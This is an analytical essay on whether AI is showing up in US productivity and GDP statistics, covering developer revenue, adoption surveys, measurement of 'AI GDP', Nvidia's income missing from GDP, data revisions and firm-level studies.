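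Anthropic's second-quarter revenue annualizes to $46 billion, so the run rate it announced in the middle of that quarter was about right. OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. That is hard to reconcile with quarterly revenue of $10 billion, even if it was growing fast, and the later figure of $50 billion is more plausible. The two companies' totals also aren't directly comparable. According to a Russian-language news report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts the full amount of its sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

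### Revenue as a function of capability

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has fitted revenue directly to the capability index. In its data, the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

$$R = R_0 \cdot 10^{(C-C_0)/15}$$

Here $R$ is revenue when the index is $C$, and $R_0$ and $C_0$ are their values at a reference date. Each extra point raises revenue by about 17%. In the group's model the index grows by 15 points a year, so the formula implies that revenue grows tenfold every year.

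This formula assumes no transmission lag, since today's revenue depends only on today's capability. The good fit doesn't show that the assumption is true. If revenue instead depended on capability six months earlier, and the index rose steadily at 15 points a year, $C$ would be 7.5 points lower in the formula at every date. That would lower revenue by a constant factor of about three, which a different value of $R_0$ would absorb, and the slope would still be tenfold per 15 points. The two versions would give different results only if progress changed speed. If capability stopped rising tomorrow, revenue would level off at once without a lag, but would roughly triple over the next six months with one.

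The AI Futures Project uses the relation to forecast AI capability rather than the economy. It estimates when AI will reach a level it calls the Automated Coder, at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company with such a system would have, find the index score that corresponds to that revenue, and use their model of computing power and research to estimate when AI will reach that score. This calculation doesn't depend on how much customers gain. Suppose the leading company earns $70 billion a year now and the forecasters guess $700 billion (an invented figure). The index would then have to rise by 15 points, which would take a year at the current pace.

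The forecasters don't fully trust the relation. They expect revenue to grow more slowly from here, by a factor of five to seven a year, which would stretch the year in the example to between 14 and 17 months. They also note that revenue depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers, and that the true curve may not be exponential. They also run the forecast from METR's time horizon and from how much AI speeds up programmers, and give most weight to the speed-up method. All three methods give similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but the forecasters chose the parameters for all three and concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

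Recent accounts fit the relation over half a year but not over a single quarter. At 15 points a year, the relation predicts that revenue will grow by 78% each quarter. Anthropic's grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. Over the two quarters together it grew 3.6-fold, compared with a predicted 3.2-fold. The leading company's growth also exaggerates the market's, since a leader has often taken customers from its rivals. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The published figures imply that the two companies' combined revenue grew between fivefold and sevenfold.

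### From a model's release to a working system

An engineer who builds large AI automation systems for companies has described how long a firm takes to turn a new capability into something it relies on, which surveys and revenue don't show. When a developer releases a model that can do something new, such as follow instructions more reliably or reason through a problem, the engineer's company looks for a use that the new ability makes profitable. It typically builds a demonstration within a few months of the release, and sometimes much sooner. Several rounds of development follow before the system goes into production. One very large customer-support project took less than a year from first demonstration to high-volume use.

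These stages add up to little more than a year. The engineer also explains why the time could stay short. Builders do the easy projects first, so later ones are harder, but better models and tools make some previously difficult projects simple. Demand for AI had also forced the company to invest heavily in conventional software. Goldman's economists look for this kind of complementary spending, and it was happening during the project rather than years later.

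Testimony like this can show that a delay of about a year is possible in a complex setting, but not that it is typical. The engineer works for a company that sells automation, names no customers and gives no count of projects that failed or never got past a demonstration. Customer support also suits AI unusually well, because firms already handle it as text and can pass difficult cases to a person. The measured delay ends when the system enters production, before anyone knows whether the customer's costs fell. Dated records of many projects, including abandoned ones, would make it possible to estimate the typical delay, and companies that build these systems must already have them.

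### How deep the adoption goes

A person who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user in most surveys. Allen reports that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. In Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick and colleagues examined individual work tasks, such as preparing research reports or driving trucks. Fewer than 3% of the tasks were done with AI by more than half of the people who perform them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a similar pattern among firms, where 57% of those that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions.

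The time saved is correspondingly small. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, asked workers how many extra hours they would have needed last week without AI. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, the saving rose from 1.4% of working hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week. Nearly all of the increase came from new users. The saving per user, calculated by dividing the time saved by the share of workers who use AI, rose from 4.5% to 4.8% while the best score on the capability index rose by about 20 points.

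This is the strongest evidence against the short-delay view, since much better models seem to have done little for the average person already using them. But the question's top answer is "more than 4 additional hours", so someone who saves fifteen hours is counted much like someone who saves five. New users may also save less time at first, which would lower the average. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. Equitable Growth attributes this partly to learning, though people who started early may simply have been more enthusiastic. If learning is the reason, workers will use AI for more tasks as they gain experience, which still implies a delay, but only of months or a few years.

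### Spending and gains

Revenue measures how much buyers spend on AI, not how much they benefit from it. If a company spends $1 million on AI and gains nothing, the developer's revenue rises by $1 million and the company's own value added falls by the same amount. Revenue could grow rapidly because companies are experimenting, because they fear falling behind, or because they are spending money on AI that nobody in the company can account for.

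The way customers pay suggests that not all of this spending is waste. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for each use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), so a disappointed customer can cut its bill at once. Few seem to be doing so. Kahawatungu reports that the filing gives net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. They probably believe they are getting something for the money, though they could be wrong, and a year is a short time to find out.

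Prices also make revenue harder to interpret. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so its investors are paying for part of what its customers use. Demand at those prices doesn't prove that customers would pay the full cost. This matters less for Anthropic, which lost $567 million on $17 billion of revenue. However, falling prices make revenue understate how quickly use is growing, and some users gain far more than they pay.

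### Whether the first users are typical

Fast early adoption would be a poor guide to later adoption if AI had reached the easiest users first. Use is highest among computer scientists (87%) and information security analysts (85%), compared with only 10% of licensed practical nurses and 8% of receptionists. Coding tools also account for much of Anthropic's rise. Extrapolating from programmers to nurses would be the same mistake as judging electricity by the first new factories.

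However, how easily AI fits a job only partly explains how much workers use it. Equitable Growth compares actual use with predictions based on how much of each job AI could in principle do. Special education teachers (71%) and laundry workers (49%) use it at about twice the predicted rate, apparently because it helps them with planning and finding information, which the predictions missed. Only 17% of medical secretaries use it, against a prediction of 61%, even though their work is mostly text on a screen and they can use AI on the same devices as everyone else. Bick and colleagues link the shortfall to sensitive records. Cheaper subscriptions and better models don't change the rules on who may see a patient's file.

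## The case that the effect is present but unrecorded, or recorded late

Some economists attribute part of the delay to the statistics rather than the economy itself. Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces, omits the work of reorganising firms. It may also omit gains from cheaper AI and free services, and the profits of the company that designs most of the chips. Other gains may appear in the figures only after years of revisions.

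### AI as an economy of its own

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates what the US AI sector would produce if it were a separate country. It treats the sector as an island that holds all the data centres and AI laboratories, imports electricity and labour, and exports the output of its models. The island's "AI GDP" is the value of what it produces minus the value of what it imports.

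The estimate combines the power that data centres use with the power each type of chip draws to calculate how many hours the chips ran. Multiplying those hours by rental prices gives spending on AI computing, which reached $219 billion in 2025, up 142% in a year. Physical computing capacity grew faster, by 214%, because newer chips do more calculations per dollar.

Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of this computing went into training and research and half into inference, meaning running models for users. They value AI services at 1.5 times the cost of inference, to allow for the developers' margin, and subtract the island's imports. In billions of dollars for 2025:

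$$\underbrace{109.6}_{\text{training}}+\underbrace{164.4}_{\text{AI services}}-\underbrace{11.9}_{\text{electricity}}-\underbrace{11.3}_{\text{labour}}\approx 251$$

That roughly equals the revenue of US passenger airlines. In dollars, AI GDP grew by 145% in 2025. The paper's far larger growth rates come from adjusting for quality.

For inference, the adjustment uses the lowest price at which a customer could buy a given level of benchmark performance. The price per token fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought roughly 35 times as many tokens as the year before. But the number of tokens per answer also grew 2.2-fold a year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as many answers of the same quality. Spending on inference grew 2.4-fold, so its real output grew about 39-fold. For training, physical computing grew 3.1-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result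 by about two thirds a year, so training output grew nearly ninefold.

The calculations for inference and training both include gains from better chips and better algorithms. Lower prices reflect both gains in inference. For training, the chip gains are included in the count of physical computing, and a separate factor accounts for better algorithms. Altogether, real AI GDP grew by 2,658% in 2025.

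The even split between training and inference is an assumption based on anecdotal accounts, and the developers' margins are uncertain. The price adjustment is better supported, since Epoch AI's separate estimate of a 13-fold annual fall is close to the 16-fold figure. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, which ties him to one of the companies whose output he is measuring.

### Why output can grow 27-fold without much gain to users

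Suppose a lawyer pays $1 for an AI summary of a contract, and a year later the price is 6 cents. She saves 94 cents on that summary and spends 90 cents of it on 15 more. She chose not to buy those 15 at $1 each, so each was worth less than $1 to her. If each is worth 10 cents, she gains 4 cents on each, or 60 cents. Her total gain is then $1.54, while the quality-adjusted output she buys has grown 16-fold.

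Timothy Taylor also argues on his blog, Conversable Economist, that extra speed and power may be worth a great deal up to some level and little beyond it. Korinek and McKelvey add that people use needlessly powerful models for simple tasks, and that higher benchmark scores may not make a model more useful. They present their index as a measure of productive capacity, not of welfare.

GDP can miss the benefits of AI. If a lawyer spends about a dollar on AI in each of two years but gets more for it in the second, her purchases look unchanged unless statisticians measure the fall in price correctly. A free chatbot adds nothing to consumer spending, however useful it is. If someone replaces a $20 translation with an equally good one from a free model, recorded spending falls by $20 even though they are no worse off.

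When the buyer is a firm, though, a wrong price for AI distorts GDP less. If statisticians overlook an improvement in the AI that a law firm buys, they understate both the developer's output and the law firm's input, and the two errors cancel. The accuracy of GDP then depends on whether statisticians capture the law firm's own output, which is hard if it charges the same fee for better advice. Errors in the price of AI sold to consumers or exported do not cancel.

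Korinek and McKelvey calculate, as an upper bound, that US growth would have been four percentage points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed into final output. They don't claim that this happened, or that AI mismeasurement is already large enough to materially change the headline figures. They defend their index as preparation for a time when it might be.

### Imported chips

GDP is domestic spending plus exports minus imports, which are subtracted because they were made in other countries. ColoradoBiz quotes an example from Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If a US shop buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, GDP mostly includes only the $500 difference.

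Technology analysts estimate that computer equipment makes up about three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre. If a company spends $10 billion on one and imports all the equipment, investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $7.5 billion, and GDP rises by $2.5 billion. This is why the boom looks much bigger in company accounts than in growth figures, as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes. Subtracting the imports is correct if foreign producers created the equipment's value.

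### Nvidia's missing income

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that Americans created a good part of the value of the servers that US data centres import. Nvidia designs chips in the United States and pays foreign contractors, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. It sells the chips abroad to server makers, who sell finished servers to US data centres. In Epoch's hypothetical example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, and the data centre pays $50,000 for it as part of a server.

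| Per chip | What GDP should include | What GDP includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending by the US data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Export of Nvidia's contribution | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Import of the finished product | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Total | +$30,000 | $0 |

Epoch looked for the missing $30,000 in every category where it might appear. Exports of goods are counted from customs records, which miss these chips because they are already abroad when Nvidia sells them. Exports of intellectual property don't include it either, because TSMC pays nothing for the designs. Another category covers goods that a US firm buys and resells abroad unaltered, but Nvidia's contractors test and package the chips before the sale. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, told Epoch that customs documents don't contain the information it would need. Taiwan correctly counts only what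 Nvidia pays Taiwanese firms, so Nvidia's share is missing from every country's GDP.

Apple's iPhones pose less of a measurement problem, although foreign contractors make them too. This is because Apple either adds its markup after a phone enters the United States or collects it through foreign affiliates, in which case the markup is recorded as an export of intellectual property.

Epoch uses Nvidia's US operating profit as a stand-in for the missing value, and estimates that official figures understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the year to mid-2026. If the profits keep growing exponentially, the shortfall reaches almost two points a year by the end of 2028. This assumes one company can sustain that growth for more than two years, so it is more a warning than a forecast. International guidelines already recommend counting such sales as exports, but BEA took five years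 to adopt the previous set of changes.

Gross domestic income (GDI) offers a partial check on Epoch's argument. It adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of spending, so it includes Nvidia's profits and should grow faster than GDP if Epoch is right. In August, BEA (2026) put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 2.2% by GDI and 1.5% by GDP. A month later, it revised these figures to 2.6% and 2.2%. GDI grew faster in both estimates, which is consistent with Epoch's argument, but the revision nearly halved the difference. GDI also has its own errors, partly because people hide income from the tax authorities.

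An earlier estimate by Goldman Sachs is less persuasive. According to Fortune (2025), the bank calculated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, and Business Insider's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP* gives the recorded part as $45 billion. Fortune attributes the difference to a rule that a chip counts towards GDP only when someone buys the final product containing it. That rule prevents double counting and does not by itself leave out any output. Even if the full $115 billion difference were missing from GDP, including it would raise annual growth by little more than 0.1 percentage points.

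Epoch's case is stronger, but it concerns income from selling AI hardware. Correcting BEA's error would raise measured US growth, but it wouldn't show that any law firm or hospital had become more productive by using AI.

### Whether the error has grown

If official figures leave out a share $m$ of output, then

$$g \approx g^{*} - \Delta m,$$

where $g$ is recorded growth, $g^{*}$ is true growth and $\Delta m$ is the change in the missing share. An economy that leaves out 5% of its output every year has the wrong level of GDP and the right growth rate. If the missing share rises from 5% to 5.3%, recorded growth that year is 0.3 points too low. To explain why growth hasn't risen, then, it isn't enough to find something that GDP leaves out.

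Nvidia's income passes this test, because the gap was close to zero in 2022. Free AI services probably pass it too, since their use has risen so quickly, but their value is much harder to estimate. But US output is roughly $30 trillion a year, so the missing output would have to grow by about $300 billion every year to hide one percentage point of growth. In dollar terms, that is more than all of Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP for 2025.

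Economists debated whether mismeasurement explained the productivity slowdown of the 2000s, when free internet services were spreading. Korinek and McKelvey accept that research's conclusion that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown and didn't match its pattern across countries. They think AI could be different because it may replace workers. Better chips and free websites raised output only through the people who used them, which limited how much statisticians could miss. This is a reason to expect larger errors if AI comes to do whole jobs, but it explains little of the flat figures so far.

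### Publication dates and revisions

Statisticians may also record an effect correctly but late. BEA publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP at roughly monthly intervals, starting about a month after the quarter ends, and then revises earlier years each September. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) gives the revision period as the first quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026. BEA (2026) explains that some of the best evidence becomes available only at the annual update, including an annual Census Bureau survey of businesses and statistics from tax returns. The same update introduced a broader price index for software, though not one specific to AI.

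Recent revisions to US GDP growth have been large. The annual growth rates below come from ARY News' *US fourth-quarter GDP growth revised lower to a 0.5% rate*, Washington Examiner's *First-quarter GDP growth revised down to 1.6% rate* (2026), Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026), BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

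| Quarter | First estimate | Second estimate | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth, 2025 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| First, 2026 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Second, 2026 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Third, 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% | None by late November |

Several of these revisions are two or three times the size of Epoch's Nvidia gap. They look bigger than they are because they are stated at annual rates: a revision of 0.9 points changes the quarter's output by only about 0.2%. They also go in both directions, so nobody can assume that the next revision will show growth that earlier estimates missed.

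The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates productivity by dividing output by its own estimate of hours worked, so productivity figures change when either is revised. In March, BLS (2026) lowered its estimate of hours for six quarters in 2024 and 2025 without changing output. This revision and growth in the fourth quarter raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. A 43-day government shutdown also delayed the productivity figures for the third quarter of 2025 by two months, according to The Productivity Institute (2026).

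### Telling a new trend from a good spell

Even with final figures, a change in trend productivity growth can be hard to detect. Williams (2026), the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, calls this the recognition problem in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*. He points out that annual US productivity growth has ranged from −2% to 7%, while average growth in its fast and slow eras differs by only about 1.5 percentage points. The slowdown of the 1970s began early in the decade, but the White House's economic advisers didn't cut their estimate of the trend sharply until 1979.

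A change in trend productivity growth takes years to detect because quarterly growth is noisy. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, a 2006 article for the New York Fed, put the standard deviation of quarterly growth at nearly 4 percentage points, and trend growth at 2.9% in fast periods and 1.3% in slow ones. If each quarter's noise is independent, the average over $n$ quarters has a standard error of about $4/\sqrt{n}$ points. The 1.6-point difference between the two trends is twice the standard error when $n$ is roughly 25, or just over six years.

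Kahn and Rich shorten the wait by using more data. In theory, hourly pay and consumption per hour worked, both adjusted for inflation, should follow the same long-run trend as productivity. If all three speed up together, chance is a less likely explanation. Their model describes each series $i$ in quarter $t$ as

$$Q_{it}=\gamma_i X_t+\lambda_i x_t+z_{it},$$

where $X_t$ is the shared trend, $x_t$ the business cycle and $z_{it}$ noise peculiar to that series. A fourth series, hours worked, helps to identify the cycle. The trend can grow at a high or a low rate and occasionally switches between them. The researchers don't choose the dates of the switches. The model estimates, for every quarter, the probability that the economy is in the high-growth regime.

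Kahn and Rich tested their model by giving it only the data available in August of each year. In hindsight, fast growth returned in 1997. The model's estimated probability of high growth rose distinctly in the 1998 data and was close to its final value in 1999, so detection took about two years. However, they designed the model after the boom, when they knew there was a switch to fast growth to find.

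The next switch was a harder test because Kahn and Rich were running the model as it happened. In mid-2005 the model began to signal slower growth, and it did so for about a year. Statisticians then revised pay data upwards and the signal disappeared, so in November 2006 Kahn and Rich reported that the strong trend was continuing. By August 2007, further revisions had convinced them that a slowdown had begun in 2004. A strong recovery in 2009 renewed the doubt. *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) reports that another set of revisions then raised the probability of slow growth from about 0.4 to 0.9. They had first recognised the slowdown about three years after it began, but it took seven years to settle the question.

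Data revisions have already changed the model's estimate once since generative AI arrived. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) reports that the model still indicated slow growth in August 2024. Three months later, after BEA had revised its figures going back to 2018, the model gave a 41% probability of fast growth. The model can detect a faster trend but can't identify its cause, and the paper, whose authors include Kahn and Rich, considered generative AI too new to have contributed much.

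The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a similar model to labour productivity and TFP separately. With data to the end of 2025, the probability of a high-growth regime was 57% for labour productivity and 21% for TFP. The economists found a similar pattern when they reran the model with data ending in 1997. Both probabilities were rising and labour productivity gave the stronger signal, but neither was conclusive. The rerun used today's revised figures, so economists in 1997 would have been even less certain.

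The resemblance to 1997 is a reason for patience, as the San Francisco Fed suggests, but only weak evidence that a boom has begun. The Cleveland Fed notes that its model's probability of fast growth also rose in the mid-1980s and early 1990s, but no sustained acceleration followed. If AI did raise the trend at the start of 2026, a clear signal would appear in 2028 if the timing matches the 1990s, and a settled answer could take until 2033 if it matches the 2000s.

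A growing measurement error would delay detection. The Cleveland Fed explains that a constant understatement of growth needn't affect when the model detects a switch from slow growth to fast, but an increase in the understatement could hide the switch. Epoch's figure of 0.3 points is about a fifth of the difference between the two regimes, so an error of that size would weaken the signal but not erase it. If the error were two points a year, the economy could switch to fast growth while the recorded trend stayed flat, though much of the hidden growth would then be Nvidia's profits.

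## What productivity and employment data show so far

AI's measured effect on productivity gets smaller as researchers move from individual tasks to firms and national economies. Experiments often find that people finish tasks much faster with AI. But most firms report no change in productivity, and economists disagree about whether national figures show any effect of AI.

### From writing code to shipping software

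*What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, collects the experimental results. In one call centre, an AI assistant raised agents' productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among the less skilled, but did nothing for the best agents. Programmers with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, finished a task 56% faster. But *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a trial in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive.

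Such experiments usually stop when the task is done. Demirer and colleagues followed the work past that point, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting software projects, and Microsoft's data on who used which AI tool. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete (2022), agents that write code alongside a developer (2025), and agents that work alone on an assigned task (2025).

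The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer who had not, using the non-adopter's figures from exactly one year earlier. By 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately, so a comparison within the same year would have understated the effect. The two groups had followed the same trend before adoption, and coding tools without AI showed very small effects in the same analysis.

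| Stage of production | Activity after adopting all three generations, as a multiple of the earlier level |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The percentages in the table are averages of each developer's own change. Less active developers had larger changes, so the total amount of code grew by less than these averages. Better tools had larger effects on both commits and releases. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%, compared with 180% and 30% for all three generations of tools together.

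Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the people who still review code and decide what to release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If AI makes the earlier output unlimited while human effort stays the same, the stage's output rises by a factor of at most

$$(1-\theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)},$$

where $\theta$ is the weight of the earlier output and $\sigma$ measures how easily it can replace human effort. The formula applies when $\sigma$ is below 1, and the researchers estimate 0.25. If $\theta$ were one half (an invented value), unlimited free code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

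Output rises further only if AI takes over some of the reviewing or firms change how they review, so waiting alone doesn't remove the limit. Part of the gap could still be a delay, since the study tracks weekly effects for only 30 weeks after adoption and a large program can take longer than that to release.

The researchers also found a moderate rise in the number of new apps in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, mostly since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Only the second explanation implies that use will catch up. The study excludes software that companies sell to other companies or write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

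### What firms report and what they expect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the executives estimated how AI had changed their firm's sales per employee over the past three years and how it would change them over the next three. 89% said AI had made no difference so far. The average estimated gain over the past three years was 0.29% in total, and it varied little among the countries except Australia, where it was 0.49%.

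The executives chose from five answers, from a large fall to a large rise, and the researchers counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. A firm that gained half a percent may well have chosen "no impact", so the average is approximate, but only a large error would change the conclusion. A gain of 0.1% a year is far too small to find in national statistics. It is also much smaller than the roughly 2% of working hours that employees say AI saves them, which suggests little of the saved time has turned into extra sales.

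The same executives expect a much larger average gain of 1.4% over the next three years, with 2.3% in the United States, 1.9% in Britain and 0.9% in each of the other two countries. If they are right, more than four fifths of the gain over the six years will come in the second half. The British forecast rose from 1.5% in early 2025 to 1.9% within the year. Executives on these panels have a good record of predicting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead. That is some reason to take their forecasts seriously, but predicting the effect of a changing technology over three years is harder.

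The American survey by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found larger effects. It covered nearly 750 executives, most of them chief financial officers, in late 2025 and early 2026. On average they thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected a 3.0% gain in 2026. The executives also estimated how much AI had changed revenue and employment. The productivity gains implied by those estimates were smaller, at about 0.8% in 2025 in finance and other highly skilled services and 0.4% elsewhere. Based on the executives' forecasts, the researchers expect these smaller gains to roughly double in 2026.

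Baslandze and colleagues think the perceived gains are larger mainly because revenue takes time to respond. A team might finish a product sooner but sell it only the following year. However, executives who have just paid for AI may also overestimate its effects, and a firm that passes its savings on to customers as lower prices may never see the gain in its revenue. Later surveys could help distinguish these explanations. If revenue is merely late, the revenue-based gains should rise to match what executives perceived in 2025. If they never do, the perceived gains were probably too high or went to customers.

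The record is longer for companies that employed AI specialists before chatbots were common. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* covers US public companies from 2018 to 2024 and measures AI investment by the number of AI-skilled employees. It reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in investment was associated with about one percentage point of extra productivity growth a year, and that the gains built up over several years. This fits the long-delay view. But most of the investment went into building the companies' own systems, which presumably takes longer than subscribing to a finished one. Companies that were already doing well could also more easily afford the specialists.

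### Industries that use more AI

If AI raises productivity, industries that use it more should show faster productivity growth. In *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, Keynes describes how economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis tested this. They asked workers how much time AI saved them and averaged the answers by industry. They then subtracted each industry's labour productivity growth rate from 2015 to 2019 from its rate between ChatGPT's release and mid-2025. This matters because industries such as information services were already growing quickly before they had generative AI.

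Productivity growth accelerated more in industries where workers saved more time. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that each extra percentage point of time saved went with 2.7 points of additional productivity growth. The correlation was 0.32, so time savings account for about a tenth of the variation among industries.

Saved time alone can't explain a figure as high as 2.7. Workers who save 1% of their hours and use them just as productively should produce about 1% more. The gain would be smaller if they spent some of the saved time on low-value tasks, as Keynes suspects. AI may help in ways that workers don't count as time saved, or the industries that use it most may have sped up for other reasons.

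The amount of AI use at the time also limited how large the effect could be. According to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, workers used AI for between 1.3% and 5.4% of all working hours in November 2024. To raise national productivity by 1%, AI would have had to make those hours between 19% and 77% more productive. Only the low end of that range is close to the experimental results.

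Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) of the Kansas City Fed also find, in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, that industries with more AI had faster productivity growth. But they conclude that AI adoption explains little of the national improvement since late 2022. A few industries account for most of the gains. An industry can benefit from AI and still have little effect on the national figure if it is small or if the largest contributions come from elsewhere. Keynes also reports that Tera Allas, an adviser at the consulting firm McKinsey, looked for the same pattern in British data and found no sign of it.

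*Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), a St. Louis Fed blog post of 22 October, reports rapid growth in output per worker in the US information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data processing. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, it grew by 13.7%, compared with 2.2% in the economy as a whole. The sector's growth had averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, so the recent figure is about six percentage points above average.

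The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but the post's data imply that each produces about four times the national average, so the sector accounts for roughly 7% of output. Six extra percentage points of growth there add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth. That is large enough to matter, and it fits Çakır Melek and Miller's finding that a few industries dominate.

The sector's rise in output per worker may have little to do with people working better with AI. The sector includes data centres, which produce a lot with few staff, so a building boom raises output per worker even if nobody's work changes. Technology companies have also been cutting jobs after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics argues that AI must be contributing, because the cuts continued while output boomed. His argument would be stronger with a separate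 figure for the parts of the sector that use AI without selling computing power.

### Starting the clock in 2017

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) finds a much larger effect of AI, partly because it starts earlier. US labour productivity grew by an average of 2% a year from 2017 to 2024, 1.2 points faster than from 2012 to 2017. Software products and software research contributed half of the 2% and about 0.6 points of the 1.2-point increase.

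Their method adds the contribution from software producers becoming more efficient to the contribution from other industries using more software. Jonathan Haskel, one of the researchers, told Keynes that they divided the periods at 2017 because the transformer was introduced that year.

The estimate is good evidence that software has mattered more since 2017. It is weaker evidence about AI because it includes payroll programs and online shops as well as language models, and only about two of the seven years of growth came after ChatGPT's release. The estimate is an average over those seven years, so it can't show whether software's contribution rose in 2018 or in 2023. It is therefore consistent with almost no delay after the transformer was introduced, or with a delay of several years.

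### The dispute over 2025

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, argued that AI's effect had become visible in national data. He estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4% (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while a running estimate put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%. Healthy growth with so few additional workers implied a jump in productivity. Brynjolfsson interpreted this as the start of a "harvest phase" after years of investment, but cautioned that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm a new trend.

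The GDP estimate he had in February was far too high. Officials later put fourth-quarter growth at 0.5%. His productivity figure was closer to the official data at first. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported productivity growth of 2.8% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025.

According to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's report on the November 2026 release, *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, revised productivity growth for the whole year was 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. Growth in 2025 was therefore strong compared with the previous decade but slower than in 2024. Anyone who credits AI with the 2025 growth has to explain why productivity grew faster a year earlier, when models were weaker and fewer people used them. If something else caused the growth in 2024, it may have continued into 2025.

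Carollo, Crane and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Brynjolfsson's in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve working paper mostly finished in June. They find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They expect large and lasting productivity effects, but think that most of the change is still ahead.

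Some of the other possible causes of higher productivity don't involve anyone working better. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, reprinted from The Economist, points out that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from less productive industries such as farming and construction, and that temporary employment has fallen sharply. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and ten produce $50. If two of the ten leave, average output rises about 1%, from $95 to almost $96, even though each remaining worker produces the same amount as before. Keynes adds that uncertainty about tariffs may have made companies reluctant to hire.

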